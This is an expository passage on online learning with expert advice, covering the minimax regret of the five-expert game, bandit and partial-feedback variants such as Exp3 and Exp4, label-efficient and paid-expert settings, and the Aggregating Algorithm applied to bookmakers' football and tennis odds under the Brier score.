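With five experts, a line in the optimal direction always runs from one tie to another. If the first and third experts keep being right, the third catches the second. In the opposite direction, either the second catches the first or the fourth catches the third, depending on which gap is smaller. The value at one tie therefore depends on the value at another. Calder and Drenska express these dependencies as a system of equations and solve it separately in three regions of the state space. The solution includes an integral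 with no elementary formula in general, but when all five experts start tied, the value is exactly 45π²/(512√2).

They must also prove that no other division gives a larger curvature in any state. They reduce this to 21 inequalities in one variable, which they prove with 147 sets of exact fractions that a computer can check without rounding. Bayraktar and his co-authors build the solution from a random process that is reflected whenever two experts tie, and they prove the inequalities by analytic arguments that can be checked without a computer.

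Calder and Drenska used ChatGPT and Claude to help develop their proof and prepare the paper. They checked both main theorems in the proof-checking language Lean, except for the step that identifies their formula as the equation's unique solution, which relies on an earlier theorem.

Near a tie, the solution is simple to apply. The algorithm starts by following each of the five experts with probability 0.2. If two of them are right in the first round and three are wrong, then with δ = 1/10,000 the algorithm should next follow each right expert with a probability of about 0.206 and each wrong expert with about 0.196.

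*The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) shows that the same division is also optimal when the number of rounds is fixed, in every state and however many rounds remain. The minimax regret is 45π^(3/2)/(256√2) times √T, which gives the 69 in the table. Lean has also checked the paper's main theorems.

### Why a tied start is a separate question

Both solutions of the five-expert game show that COMB is optimal only in states where the first and second experts are tied and the third and fourth are also tied. The order within each tied pair is arbitrary, and swapping the names within both pairs turns COMB's division into the optimal one, so the two divisions are equivalent. In every other state, COMB's division has a strictly smaller curvature than the optimal one.

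These states form a thin set, because a state has five coordinates and the two ties leave only three of them free. The conjecture concerns a game that starts with all five experts tied, which is a state in this set, so the set's thinness alone does not refute the conjecture for five experts. To refute it, one has to follow the game under COMB and show how much COMB loses along the way.

The game can leave the set immediately. If COMB makes three experts right and two wrong in the first round, the third and fourth ranks are no longer tied. But a gap of one mistake has almost no effect in a long game. COMB's disadvantage matters only when the gaps become comparable to 1/√δ, or about 100 mistakes in the example. A proof has to show that a game under COMB spends enough of its time in such states to lower the total regret by a fixed percentage. This requires analyzing the original game round by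 round, as well as the differential equation.

Calder and Drenska state that they have such a proof for five or more experts and will publish it in a companion paper. The 4 November 2026 version of their five-expert paper still lists the companion as in preparation. The numerical evidence also points against the conjecture, but nobody has yet published a refutation for the tied start.

### Six or more experts

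Calder and Drenska (2026), in *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts*, proved that with six or more experts, no adversary that divides the experts by rank in the same way in every state can be optimal everywhere. The result covers games of both random and fixed length. It still holds if the division can change with the number of rounds left.

The proof uses the five-expert solution. Suppose a single division were optimal in every state with six experts. When the sixth expert is far behind, he has almost no chance of affecting the result, so the division of the other five must be optimal for five. The first and third ranks must therefore oppose the second, fourth and fifth, which leaves only the sixth expert to place. Calder and Drenska rule out putting him with the first and third by calculating how much regret remains when the leader is far ahead. They rule out putting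 him with the second, fourth and fifth by using equations that the value must satisfy when experts are tied.

The optimal adversary for six experts must therefore consider the sizes of the gaps as well as the order of the experts. Gravin, Peres and Sivan had already seen this behaviour with four experts in games of moderate length. It disappears in the limit for four experts but remains for six or more. As with COMB, this result about all states does not determine how much a fixed division loses from a tied start.

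The exact minimax regret is unknown for every K above five. For six experts, Calder and Drenska give lower and upper bounds of about 0.615 and 0.706 on the regret times √δ, which correspond to 62 and 71 mistakes in a game with a mean length of 10,000 rounds.

For very many experts, the leading term is known. The regret times √δ approaches

√(π ln K / 8),

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1 as K grows. This is Hedge's bound for fixed length, √(T ln K / 2), averaged over the random lengths. The formula is also an upper bound for every K, but a loose one when K is small. For five experts it gives 80 mistakes in the example, compared with the true value of 61.

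Calder and Drenska cite an algorithm by Cai and colleagues that achieves this leading term without being given δ. When K is large, its regret after T rounds is close to √(T ln K / 2) for every T, even though it is not given T in advance. The extra factor of √2 in the bound for Hedge with a falling learning rate is therefore avoidable when there are many experts.

It is also unknown whether, with six or more experts, the minimax regret for a fixed length can exceed 2/√π times the value for random stopping. The ratio cannot be smaller than 2/√π, because an adversary who knows the length can adapt to it. The ratio equals 2/√π for up to five experts and approaches it again as K grows, but the proof of equality requires one division of the experts by rank to be optimal in every state.

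## The same task when less is revealed

Suppose that ten experts each name the bird in each of 10,000 photographs, one photograph per round. With full feedback, an ornithologist names the species after each round, so the algorithm can check all ten answers, and Hedge keeps its expected regret to at most 107 mistakes. If an algorithm learns less after each round, its regret guarantee is weaker, by an amount that depends on which experts' costs it can still work out.

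### Only the chosen expert's cost

In this version, each expert hands in a sealed answer. The algorithm submits one of them unopened and learns only whether it was right. This is called bandit feedback, and it gives no information about the other nine experts.

Following the expert with the best observed record can now fail badly. Suppose expert A errs on 40 per cent of the photographs and expert B on 20 per cent, and the algorithm tries each once, then always follows the one with the lower observed error rate. With probability 0.12, A's first answer is right and B's is wrong. B's observed error rate is then 100 per cent, and A's can never get that high, so the algorithm never returns to B. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes about 2,000 more mistakes than B. With full feedback, the algorithm would update B's error rate every round and soon switch to B.

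The algorithm therefore has to keep trying experts who look worse. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) describes this as a trade-off between exploration (trying each option to find the best one) and exploitation (choosing the option that seems best so far).

### Estimating the hidden costs

The algorithm Exp3 estimates every expert's cost from the one cost that is revealed. If it picks an expert with probability p and sees a cost of c, it records a cost of c/p for that expert and 0 for all the others. For example, an expert with a true cost of 0.6 and a 0.2 probability of being picked gets a recorded cost of 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6. The same calculation works for every expert who has some chance of being picked, so the estimates are unbiased.

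Exp3 is Hedge with these estimates in place of the true costs. After each round it multiplies the chosen expert's weight by e^(−ηc/p) and leaves the other weights unchanged.

The name stands for exploration, exploitation and exponentiation. Slivkins presents a version that also picks at random in a small share of the rounds, but notes that the proof works without this step because Hedge never gives any expert zero probability.

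If an oblivious adversary sets the costs, a bound on expected regret in the recorded costs also holds for the true costs. The algorithm's recorded and true totals have the same average, as do those of the expert with the lowest true total. The lowest recorded total on the panel is never higher than that expert's recorded total, so the expected true regret is no larger than the expected recorded regret. The recorded costs depend on the algorithm's earlier picks, but Hedge's bound still applies because its proof allows for an adaptive adversary.

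### Where the factor K comes from

Recorded costs can be far above 1, so the sharpest proof for Hedge no longer applies. The proof that uses a parabola still does. It limits regret to (ln K)/η plus η/2 times the sum, over all rounds, of

Σₑ p(e) × (recorded cost of e)².

With full feedback this is an average of squared costs, so it is at most 1 in each round. In Exp3 only the picked expert contributes, and his contribution is p × (c/p)², or c²/p. The algorithm picks expert e with probability p(e), so the average of the sum is

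Σₑ p(e) × c(e)²/p(e) = Σₑ c(e)² ≤ K.

The probabilities cancel because an expert with a small probability is chosen rarely but contributes a large term when it is. The regret bound becomes (ln K)/η + ηKT/2, which equals √(2KT ln K) at the best learning rate η.

Slivkins also gives a cruder argument, which uses the largest possible recorded cost instead of the average squared recorded cost. If the algorithm picks uniformly at random in a fraction γ of the rounds, no recorded cost exceeds K/γ, and regret is at most of order T^(2/3) × (K ln K)^(1/3). This bound grows faster with T, but the argument works for any full-feedback algorithm with a guarantee like Hedge's.

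No algorithm can avoid the factor of K under bandit feedback. Suppose that all the experts guess at random except one, who is right slightly more often, by ε. Recognizing him takes about 1/ε² observations of his answers. With full feedback the algorithm observes every expert in each round, but with bandit feedback it observes only one, so the search takes about K/ε² rounds. If ε is near √(K/T), the rounds run out before the algorithm can identify the better expert, and the regret is about εT, or √(KT). Slivkins credits Audibert and Bubeck with an algorithm that achieves regret of this order, without the extra logarithm in Exp3's bound.

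For 10,000 rounds, the rates compare as follows. The second and third columns leave out constant factors.

| K | Full feedback, √(T ln K) | Bandit feedback, √(KT) | Ratio | Exp3's bound, √(2KT ln K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 152 | 316 | 2.1 | 679 |
| 1,000 | 263 | 3,162 | 12.0 | 11,754 |

With 1,000 experts, Exp3's bound exceeds the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The two rates imply that reaching the same gap per round takes K/ln K times as many rounds under bandit feedback, or about four times as many with ten experts and 145 times with 1,000.

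### Many experts, few actions

If 1,000 experts choose among ten species, many of them must agree. An algorithm that reads all the answers before submitting one therefore learns something about every expert who gave that answer. From here on, N is the number of experts and K is the number of actions they can recommend. Exp3 covers the case where no expert ever changes its recommendation.

Auer and colleagues' algorithm for the general case is Exp4. It draws an expert using Hedge's probabilities and takes the action that expert recommends. If the action costs c and the experts who recommended it have total probability q, Exp4 records a cost of c/q for each of them and 0 for the other experts.

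The calculation above now sums over actions instead of experts. The supporters of the chosen action together contribute q × (c/q)², or c²/q, and the algorithm takes that action with probability q, so each action adds c² to the average. The average is again a sum of squared costs, one for each action, so it is at most K however many experts there are. The regret is at most √(2KT ln N). With 1,000 experts, ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this is 1,175, a tenth of Exp3's bound for 1,000 separate experts.

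Exp4's bound depends on N only through its logarithm, so the experts can even be plans for switching between actions. Slivkins counts at most (KT)^S plans with S switches. With ten actions and five switches, Exp4's bound is about 3,393. There are far too many plans to run Exp4 on them directly, but Auer and colleagues modified Exp3 into a fast algorithm with nearly the same guarantee.

The exact growth rate for this problem remained open for more than twenty years. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025) proved in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* that the rate is √(KT ln(N/K)), up to a constant factor, when there are more experts than actions. This refuted a conjecture that the rate was √(KT ln N / ln K).

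Their adversary divides the actions into pairs and assigns each expert to one pair. In every round, exactly one action in each pair is right. All the experts guess at random except one, who is right slightly more often. Trying either action in a pair shows how all of that pair's experts did, so the algorithm has full feedback within a pair. It still has to examine about K/2 pairs one after another, and each takes about ln(N/K)/ε² rounds, where ε is the better expert's advantage. The adversary also repeats a pair's advice until the algorithm tries that pair, so reading the advice in the meantime does not help.

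### Learning only whether the answer was right

The same reasoning applies to any yes/no prediction: right/wrong feedback is equivalent to full feedback if the algorithm can see every expert's answer. For example, if the experts predict whether a photograph shows a robin and the algorithm is told that its own "yes" was wrong, the correct label must be "no", so it can score every expert.

With ten species, learning only that an answer was wrong leaves nine possibilities. Suppose that one of 1,000 experts is perfect, and the algorithm always gives the most popular answer among experts who may still be perfect. If it learns the species after each round, it makes at most nine mistakes, the same limit as for majority vote with two labels. If it learns only that its answer was wrong, it can drop only the experts who gave that answer. They may be just a tenth of those remaining, so the limit rises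 to 65 mistakes.

The difference grows when the best expert errs too. Suppose ten experts each name a different species in every round, and a deterministic algorithm is told "wrong" 209 rounds in a row. Each "wrong" counts against only the expert whose species the algorithm guessed. The algorithm must have followed at least one of the experts in 20 or fewer of those rounds, and that expert may have been right in all the others. An adversary can therefore force 209 mistakes while the best expert makes at most 20. With full feedback, a weighted vote would make at most 56 mistakes.

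Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, determined the general rate. With K labels, at least K experts and a best expert who makes L mistakes, a randomized algorithm facing an adaptive adversary makes a number of mistakes of order

K × (log_K N + L).

For two labels, this reduces to the familiar log₂ N + L. The number of rounds does not appear, so the result is most useful when the best expert rarely errs.

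They also compared the two kinds of feedback for classes of rules. When some rule in the class is perfect, right/wrong feedback multiplies the optimal expected number of mistakes by at most a constant times K, and for some classes the increase is that large. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, had proved a limit of 8K log K on this factor. Deterministic algorithms cannot avoid the logarithm. Random choice can reduce mistakes by a factor of order K with right/wrong feedback, but by at most half with full feedback.

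The type of adversary also affects the optimal number of mistakes here, although it makes no difference with full feedback. Filmus and colleagues found a gap of order K between adaptive and oblivious adversaries, though their example needs a slightly broader model than a class of rules. They left open whether each mistake by the best expert must add K mistakes or only one to the algorithm's total when the adversary is oblivious.

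In long games where even the best rule errs often, the price can almost vanish. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, showed that the optimal regret for N rules and K labels is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of

N + √T and √(KT ln N).

With 100 rules, 1,000 labels and 10,000 rounds, the first expression is 200 and the second is 6,786. As long as the number of rules, N, is no more than about √T, where T is the number of rounds, regret grows as it would with full feedback, and the number of labels hardly matters.

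This is possible because only one label is correct in each round. Subtracting 1 from every cost leaves regret unchanged and gives the correct label a cost of −1 and every other label a cost of 0. The sum of squared costs that gave Exp4 its factor of K is then 1. However, the recorded costs become negative and can be enormous, which makes exponential weights unstable. Erez and colleagues add a term that stops the probabilities from changing too abruptly, and this term produces the N in the bound. They also proved that the √(KT) rate is unavoidable for a large class of rules, even if the photographs and labels are independent random draws.

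### Buying labels

In label-efficient prediction, the algorithm sees all the advice but must decide in each round whether to obtain the label, for example because the ornithologist charges for each identification.

The simplest method is to request the label with probability q in each round and divide every observed cost by q. The bound on the average square in the regret proof rises from 1 to 1/q, so the regret bound becomes √(2T ln N / q). With ten experts and about 1,000 labels in 10,000 rounds, this is 679, compared with 215 from the same proof when every label is revealed. Exp3 has the same bound with ten experts because it also receives a tenth of all the costs.

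In the worst case, an algorithm can do little better than flip a coin to decide whether to request each label. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, cite a lower bound on regret with m labels of a constant times T√(ln(N − 1)/m). An algorithm must therefore request labels in a fixed share of all rounds to keep regret of order √T. Castro and colleagues looked for ways to use fewer labels in easier cases, and considered only yes/no predictions.

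Their algorithm requests a label more often when the experts disagree. Let x be the share of total weight on experts who say "yes". When the learning rate is small, the algorithm can request the label with a probability of about 4x(1 − x) and keep Hedge's full bound, (ln N)/η + ηT/8. It requests the label every time if the weight is evenly split, with probability 0.36 if 90 per cent of the weight is on one side, and with probability about 0.04 if 99 per cent is.

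The formula comes from the variance in Hedge's proof. If the algorithm draws an expert by weight, the variance of that expert's cost is x(1 − x), while the proof allows for up to 1/4. Requesting labels with probability q divides the effective variance by q, so q can fall to 4x(1 − x) before the effective variance exceeds 1/4. Castro and colleagues add η/3 to this probability, so the algorithm still sometimes requests a label when all the experts agree.

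When one expert is perfect, the algorithm instead requests the label with probability 1/log₂(1/s), where s is the minority's share of the experts with no known mistakes. This probability is 1 for an even split, ½ when s is ¼, ⅓ when s is ⅛, and zero when these experts all agree. The expected number of mistakes is still at most log₂ N.

If the best expert's expected cost is lower than every other expert's by at least Δ in each round, the number of labels grows only like √T/Δ², ignoring logarithms. The constants are large, so with ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the proven limit is more than one label per round whatever the value of Δ. With a million rounds and Δ = 0.5, it is about 497,000 labels. In the simulations, though, the algorithm predicted about as well as one that saw every label, while using far fewer.

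### Consulting and paying experts

Sometimes the advice is the expensive part. A patient cannot ask every doctor in the country, and running 1,000 large models on each photograph may take too long. *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (2013) considers an algorithm that consults M of the N experts in each round, takes one of K actions and sees only that action's cost. The lowest regret it can guarantee is, up to logarithmic factors,

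√(min{K, M} × NT/M).

With 1,000 experts, ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the expression is 3,162 whether the algorithm consults one expert or ten. It falls to 1,000 with 100 experts and to 316 with all 1,000. Consulting up to ten experts doesn't lower it because they may all recommend different actions, and the algorithm learns the cost of only one action. When it consults more than ten, some of them must agree, so one observed cost can apply to several experts.

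Seeing a second expert in each round can help much more if the algorithm may blend forecasts. *Fast rates for prediction with limited expert advice* (2021) studies independent, identically distributed data and costs such as the squared error, which penalize large errors disproportionately. The algorithm trains for T rounds and then forecasts. If it sees one expert per training round, its expected cost on new data can exceed the best expert's by order 1/√T. If it sees two experts per round and can blend two in the final forecast, the excess falls to order 1/T.

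The method first eliminates experts that another expert has clearly outperformed, then averages the two remaining experts who disagree most. For example, if one thermometer reads two degrees too high and another reads two degrees too low, each has a squared error of 4, but the average of their readings is correct. Measuring how much two experts disagree requires observing both in the same round.

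van der Hoeven, Pike-Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Trading-Off Payments and Accuracy in Online Classification with Paid Stochastic Experts*, let the payment affect the quality of the advice. A human annotator may take more care for more money, and a program may need more computing time to give a better answer. In each round the algorithm decides how much to pay each expert, reads their yes/no answers, makes a prediction and sees the correct label. Its cost is its mistakes plus a multiple of the payments.

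The algorithm gets only partial feedback here even when it sees the label, because the label shows how an expert did for today's fee but not how he would have done for half of it. The algorithm must therefore explore different payments. A standard bandit method that tries a grid of payments has regret of order T^(2/3). Van der Hoeven and colleagues reduce this to order N² × (ln T) × √T, assuming that the experts err independently and that a small change in payment changes accuracy only a little.

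The guarantee is weaker than the rate suggests. With four experts and 10,000 rounds, N² × (ln T) × √T is about 14,700, which is more than the number of rounds. The benchmark also uses an upper limit on the error of the best vote instead of the actual error. For three independent experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time, that limit is 0.58, whereas a simple majority vote errs with probability 0.10. In simulations, the algorithm did clearly better than the standard method.

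### Asking before choosing

An algorithm can also receive more than full feedback. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm still sees all the costs after every round. In up to k of the T rounds, it can also make a query before it chooses, which reveals the expert that will have the lowest cost. The optimal regret is then of order min{√T, T/k}, ignoring its dependence on the number of experts. For 10,000 rounds, 1,000 queries reduce this expression from 100 to 10.

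Di Gregorio, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes*, found that a much weaker question is just as useful. In each of k rounds the algorithm names two experts and asks which will have the lower cost. The answer is wrong with probability δ. The optimal regret is of order

min{√(T ln N), T ln N / (k|1 − 2δ|)}.

An answer that is wrong half of the time is useless, but one that is wrong 90 per cent of the time is as useful as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, because the algorithm can learn to do the opposite. The algorithm does not need to know δ in advance.

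The algorithm draws both experts with Hedge's probabilities and, if the probe's answers are reliable, follows the one the probe shows to be better. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one will be right and the other wrong. Picking at random has an expected cost of ½. With a correct probe, the algorithm errs only if it draws the wrong expert twice, which happens with probability ¼. The probe therefore reduces the expected cost by ¼, which equals the variance of the cost under Hedge's probabilities. Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that a correct probe always reduces the expected cost by at least this variance.

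Hedge's regret also comes from rounds with high variance. If the variances sum to V over the game, regret without probes is at most of order √(V ln N), apart from a smaller term. Correct probes in k randomly chosen rounds reduce regret by about kV/T. Subtracting this reduction from the bound leaves at most a constant times T ln N / k, whatever V is.

The constants again matter for games of moderate length. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 correct probes, the rate without constants is 23, but the proven regret bound is about 580. Hedge guarantees regret of at most 107 without any probes, and the proven bound falls below 107 only after about 5,600 probes.

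The adversary must also not know in advance which rounds will have a probe. Otherwise it could set every expert's cost to zero in those rounds. The comparisons would then be useless, and regret would be of order √(T − k).

Under bandit feedback, even the stronger question helps little in the worst case. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that k questions about the best option still leave regret of order √(T − k). With 5,000 questions in 10,000 rounds, this is about 71, compared with 100 without questions and 2 at the full-feedback rate of T/k. In the paper's example, each answer reveals the best option for that round, but the answers follow the same pattern whichever option is better on average. The algorithm must learn which option is better on average from the other rounds, where it sees only the cost of the option it chose.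 If the options' costs are independent, the questions help about as much as they do with full feedback, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the number of options.

### When the choice changes the outcome

In the bird task, the correct label exists whether or not anyone reveals it, so a larger budget can restore full feedback. A bank that refuses a loan cannot buy the missing information, because without a loan nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid. Likewise, a doctor who prescribes one drug never sees how the same patient would have responded to the other at that moment.

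A bank learns more from approving a loan than from refusing it. If it approves, it sees whether the customer repays and also knows what refusing would have cost, but if it refuses, it knows only the result of refusing. A doctor choosing between two drugs learns only the outcome of the chosen drug, whichever it is.

Exp4 still works if the decision is partly random. Suppose that 1,000 rules each recommend one of two drugs for each of 10,000 patients, and the cost is 1 if the patient does not recover. Exp4's regret is at most 526 patients. If doctors could see the outcomes of both drugs for each patient, Hedge's regret would be at most 186. The difference is moderate because there are only two actions. The estimates show how well a rule works on average, but not what the other drug would have done for a particular patient.

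The method fails if some choice has a probability of zero. A bank that never lends to people below a certain credit score has no data on whether they would repay, so it cannot evaluate a rule that would lend to them. If it lends to one in 50 of them at random, each default has to count 50 times, so a few defaults can change the estimate greatly. The bank also has to make loans it expects to lose money on, and the doctor has to give some patients the drug that currently looks worse.

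Dividing by probabilities corrects only for the missing costs of the current round, not for the effect of earlier choices on later costs. Slivkins mentions a website whose new layout gradually changes its users' habits, and a news site whose choice of articles attracts some readers and drives others away. Similarly, a loan that goes badly can damage the borrower's credit record and make a later default more likely. If the bank had followed a different lending rule from the start, it would then have faced different applicants, and only policy regret takes that into account.

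## Probability forecasts from bookmakers' odds

Betting records give full feedback because all the odds and results are public. *Prediction With Expert Advice For The Brier Game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2009) treats bookmakers as the experts. Over about 9,000 football matches, its algorithm's regret never exceeded 1.3, whereas Hedge's general bound for that many matches and the same loss function is 193. The regret can be this low because the loss function favours an algorithm that blends the experts' forecasts instead of picking one.

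### From odds to probabilities

The football data cover 8,999 matches in five English leagues between 2005 and 2009, with odds from eight bookmakers. The tennis data cover 10,087 matches between 2004 and 2007, with odds from four.

Suppose a bookmaker pays 1.50 per unit staked on a home win, 4 on a draw and 7 on an away win. The reciprocals of these odds, 0.667, 0.250 and 0.143, look like probabilities but add up to 1.06. The excess over 1 is the bookmaker's margin, which was usually between 0.05 and 0.15 in the football data. The simplest correction divides each reciprocal by their sum, which gives 0.629, 0.236 and 0.135. Vovk and Zhdanov instead raise all three reciprocals to the same power, chosen so that the results add up to 1. This gives 0.648, 0.227 and 0.125.

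Victor Khutsishvili derived this formula from the way bookmakers price double bets. If a bookmaker considers two events independent, the odds on both happening are the product of the separate odds, just as the probability of both is the product of the separate probabilities. A single function that converts every probability into odds must therefore be a power of the probability. The formula also cuts the probabilities of outsiders the most, which corrects for bettors' tendency to stake too much on them. It lowered every bookmaker's total cost, by 0.7 to 5.8 in football and by 1.3 to 11.6 in tennis. These reductions are about as large as the differences between bookmakers.

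Vovk and Zhdanov measure cost with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and result over all possible outcomes. It ranges from 0 to 2. The forecast above scores 0.352² + 0.227² + 0.125² = 0.19 after a home win and 1.24 after an away win.

The best football bookmaker's cost averaged 0.621 per match, compared with 0.667 for a forecaster who gives each outcome a probability of one third. In tennis, the best bookmaker's cost averaged 0.390, compared with 0.5 for a forecaster who gives each player a probability of one half.

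The algorithm's regret peaked at 1.23 in football, where the theoretical bound is 2.08, and at 1.11 in tennis, where the bound is 1.39. Many matches take place at the same time, but updating the weights only after all of them had finished made almost no difference.

The bookmakers' records were very similar, so these data are not a severe test of an algorithm's ability to find a good expert. Always copying the worst bookmaker would have led to a final regret of only 10.9 in football and 18.5 in tennis.

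### Why a blend can beat a random pick

Suppose one bookmaker gives a tennis player a 0.9 chance of winning, another gives 0.5, and the algorithm gives them equal weight. If the player wins, the bookmakers' Brier losses are 0.02 and 0.50, so choosing one of them at random gives an average loss of 0.26. Predicting the average of their forecasts, 0.7, gives a loss of only 0.18. If the opponent wins, choosing at random gives an average loss of 1.06, and the averaged forecast gives 0.98. Averaging the forecasts reduces the loss by 0.08 in either case, which is twice the variance of the two forecasts.

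This is an example of Jensen's inequality. A cost is convex if its graph, as a function of the forecast, never rises above a straight line joining two of its points. For any such cost and any weights w that add up to 1,

cost(Σₑ w(e) × forecast of e) ≤ Σₑ w(e) × cost(forecast of e).

The right-hand side is the expected cost of picking one expert at random with probabilities w. Any bound on Hedge's expected regret therefore holds with certainty for the blend's regret, as it did for the gambler who split his stake.

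How far blending reduces the loss below the experts' average depends on the loss function, and the inequality does not give the amount. With absolute error, the two forecasts above have losses of 0.1 and 0.5 if the player wins, and the blend has a loss of 0.3, which is their average. With a curved loss such as the Brier score, blending gives the largest reduction when the experts disagree, which is also when following the wrong one adds the most loss. For some loss functions, this reduction is large enough to remove the part of the regret bound that grows with T.

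### Logarithmic cost and the Bayesian mixture

The calculation is simplest for logarithmic cost, which is −ln q, where q is the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The cost is 0.11 if q is 0.9, 2.30 if q is 0.1, and infinite if q is 0. Hedge's proof requires bounded costs, so it does not apply here.

The Bayesian mixture starts every expert with a weight of 1/K. In each round it forecasts the weighted average of the experts' probabilities, then multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the actual outcome. This is Bayes's rule with equal prior probabilities. It is also Hedge's update with η = 1, because e^(−cost) equals q.

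Let W(t) be the total weight after round t, so W(0) = 1, and let L be the best expert's total cost.

1. The mixture's probability for the actual outcome in round t is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities for it, which equals W(t)/W(t−1).
2. The mixture's cost in that round is therefore −ln(W(t)/W(t−1)). Adding these costs over all rounds cancels every total except the first and last, which leaves −ln W(T).
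3. The best expert alone has a final weight of e^(−L)/K, so W(T) ≥ e^(−L)/K.
4. Taking logarithms gives a total cost of at most L + ln K.

The regret is therefore at most ln K for every T. The first two steps here are exact equalities, whereas Hedge's proof uses Hoeffding's lemma, which adds as much as η/8 to the bound in each round. The ln K bound holds even if no expert's probabilities are correct.

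For example, suppose the two bookmakers above repeat their forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5 for three matches, and the player wins twice and then loses. The first bookmaker gives this sequence a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the second gives it 0.125. The mixture's three forecasts are 0.7, 0.757 and 0.806, so it gives the sequence a probability of 0.7 × 0.757 × 0.194 = 0.103, the average of 0.081 and 0.125. Its total cost is 2.27 and the better bookmaker's is 2.08, so the regret is 0.19, which is below the bound of ln 2, or 0.69.

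No algorithm can guarantee regret below ln K. Suppose each of K experts is certain of a different sequence of results. The probabilities that an algorithm gives to these K sequences add up to at most 1, so at least one sequence gets 1/K or less. If that sequence occurs, the algorithm's total log loss is at least ln K, while the expert who predicted it has zero loss.

### Mixable costs

The AdaHedge algorithm, described earlier, uses the "mix loss" of a round, which is

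−(1/η) ln Σₑ p(e) e^(−η c(e)),

where p(e) is expert e's share of the total weight and c(e) is that expert's cost. Over a whole game the mix losses add up to at most L + (ln K)/η. For logarithmic cost with η = 1, the blend's cost equals the mix loss exactly.

Vovk generalized this property. A cost is η-mixable if, for any forecasts and weights, there is one forecast whose cost is no more than the mix loss whichever outcome occurs. His Aggregating Algorithm makes such a forecast in every round, so its regret is at most (ln K)/η for every T. Chris Watkins proved that no algorithm can guarantee a constant lower than (ln K)/η when η is the largest value for which the cost is mixable. If a cost is not mixable for any η, no algorithm can keep regret below a fixed constant.

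For the Brier score, the Aggregating Algorithm's forecast differs slightly from the weighted average of the forecasts. With the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.5, equal weights and η = 1, the mix loss is 0.231 if the player wins and 0.911 if the player loses. The simple average of 0.7 would have a Brier loss of 0.98 if the player loses, which exceeds the mix loss. The Aggregating Algorithm forecasts 0.670, which has a Brier loss of 0.218 if the player wins and 0.897 if the player loses, below the mix loss in both cases.

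To find this forecast, the algorithm computes the mix loss G for each outcome. It then finds the number s for which the differences s − G add up to 2, counting negative differences as zero. Each outcome's probability is half its difference. In the example, s is 1.571, so the player's probability is (1.571 − 0.231)/2 = 0.670.

Vovk showed in 1990 that squared error is mixable when there are two outcomes. Vovk and Zhdanov later proved that the Brier score is mixable up to η = 1 for any number of outcomes, which gives a regret bound of ln K. They represent each forecast by a point with one coordinate per outcome, equal to e^(−η × loss). Averaging the experts' points by weight gives a point whose coordinates correspond to the mix losses. If the surface formed by all possible forecasts bulges away from the origin, some forecast on it has a loss no greater than the mix loss, whatever the outcome.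 Vovk and Zhdanov calculated the surface's curvature and found that it bulges outward everywhere when η is below 1, but when η is above 1 it bends inward near forecasts that split the probability evenly between two outcomes.

With absolute error, the curve bends inward for every η, so the loss is not mixable. For example, suppose two experts with equal weight forecast 0 and 1. With η = 1, the mix loss is 0.38 for either outcome, but every forecast has a loss of at least 0.5 for one of them. Regret of order √T is therefore unavoidable when coin tosses decide the outcomes, as an earlier section showed. Under the Brier score, the same two experts are easy to beat on coin tosses, because each has an average loss of 1 per round, while a forecaster who always says 0.5 has a loss of 0.5.

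The bound of ln K grows slowly with the number of experts, from 2.1 for eight experts to 13.8 for a million. It also stays fairly low when the benchmark may switch experts. According to *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* (2026), regret relative to a plan with m switches can be of order m ln(KT) for mixable costs, compared with √(Tm ln(KT)) for bounded costs in general. If each plan with at most five switches counts as an expert, the bound for the football data is about 53.

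### Rival algorithms on the same matches

An ordinary weighted average is simpler to compute but has a weaker guarantee. A cost is exp-concave if the cost of the weighted average never exceeds the mix loss, and *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) explains that this is a special case of mixability. For the Brier score, exp-concavity requires a lower learning rate than mixability does. The resulting regret bounds are (16/3) ln K with three outcomes and 4 ln K with two. This gives 11.1 for the football data and 5.5 for the tennis data.

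The weighted average's regret was much lower than these bounds. With the learning rates that minimize the bounds, it peaked at 1.41 in football and 2.06 in tennis. With η = 1, the rate the Aggregating Algorithm uses, the peaks were 1.23 and 1.12, almost the same as that algorithm's peaks.

*Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007, revised 2008), an earlier version of the study, compares more algorithms. It uses 6,473 of the football matches, all the tennis matches and the simpler conversion of odds. The table shows each algorithm's highest regret.

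| Algorithm | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregating Algorithm | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Weighted average, η = 1 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Weighted average, η from its own bound | 1.66 | 2.45 |
| Hedge, best η in hindsight | 2.37 | 1.42 |
| Follow the leader | 2.80 | 1.56 |
| Simple average of all bookmakers | 2.54 | 3.79 |
| Bayesian mixture | 1.06 | 4.65 |
| Bound for the Aggregating Algorithm, ln K | 2.08 | 1.39 |

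Hedge's cost exceeded the best bookmaker's by more than ln K on both data sets, even though Vovk and Zhdanov chose its learning rate after seeing the results. Hedge picks one bookmaker at random, so it cannot benefit from combining their forecasts. The Bayesian mixture did best in football and worst in tennis. Its weights depend on logarithmic costs, so it may favour a bookmaker that does not have the best Brier score.

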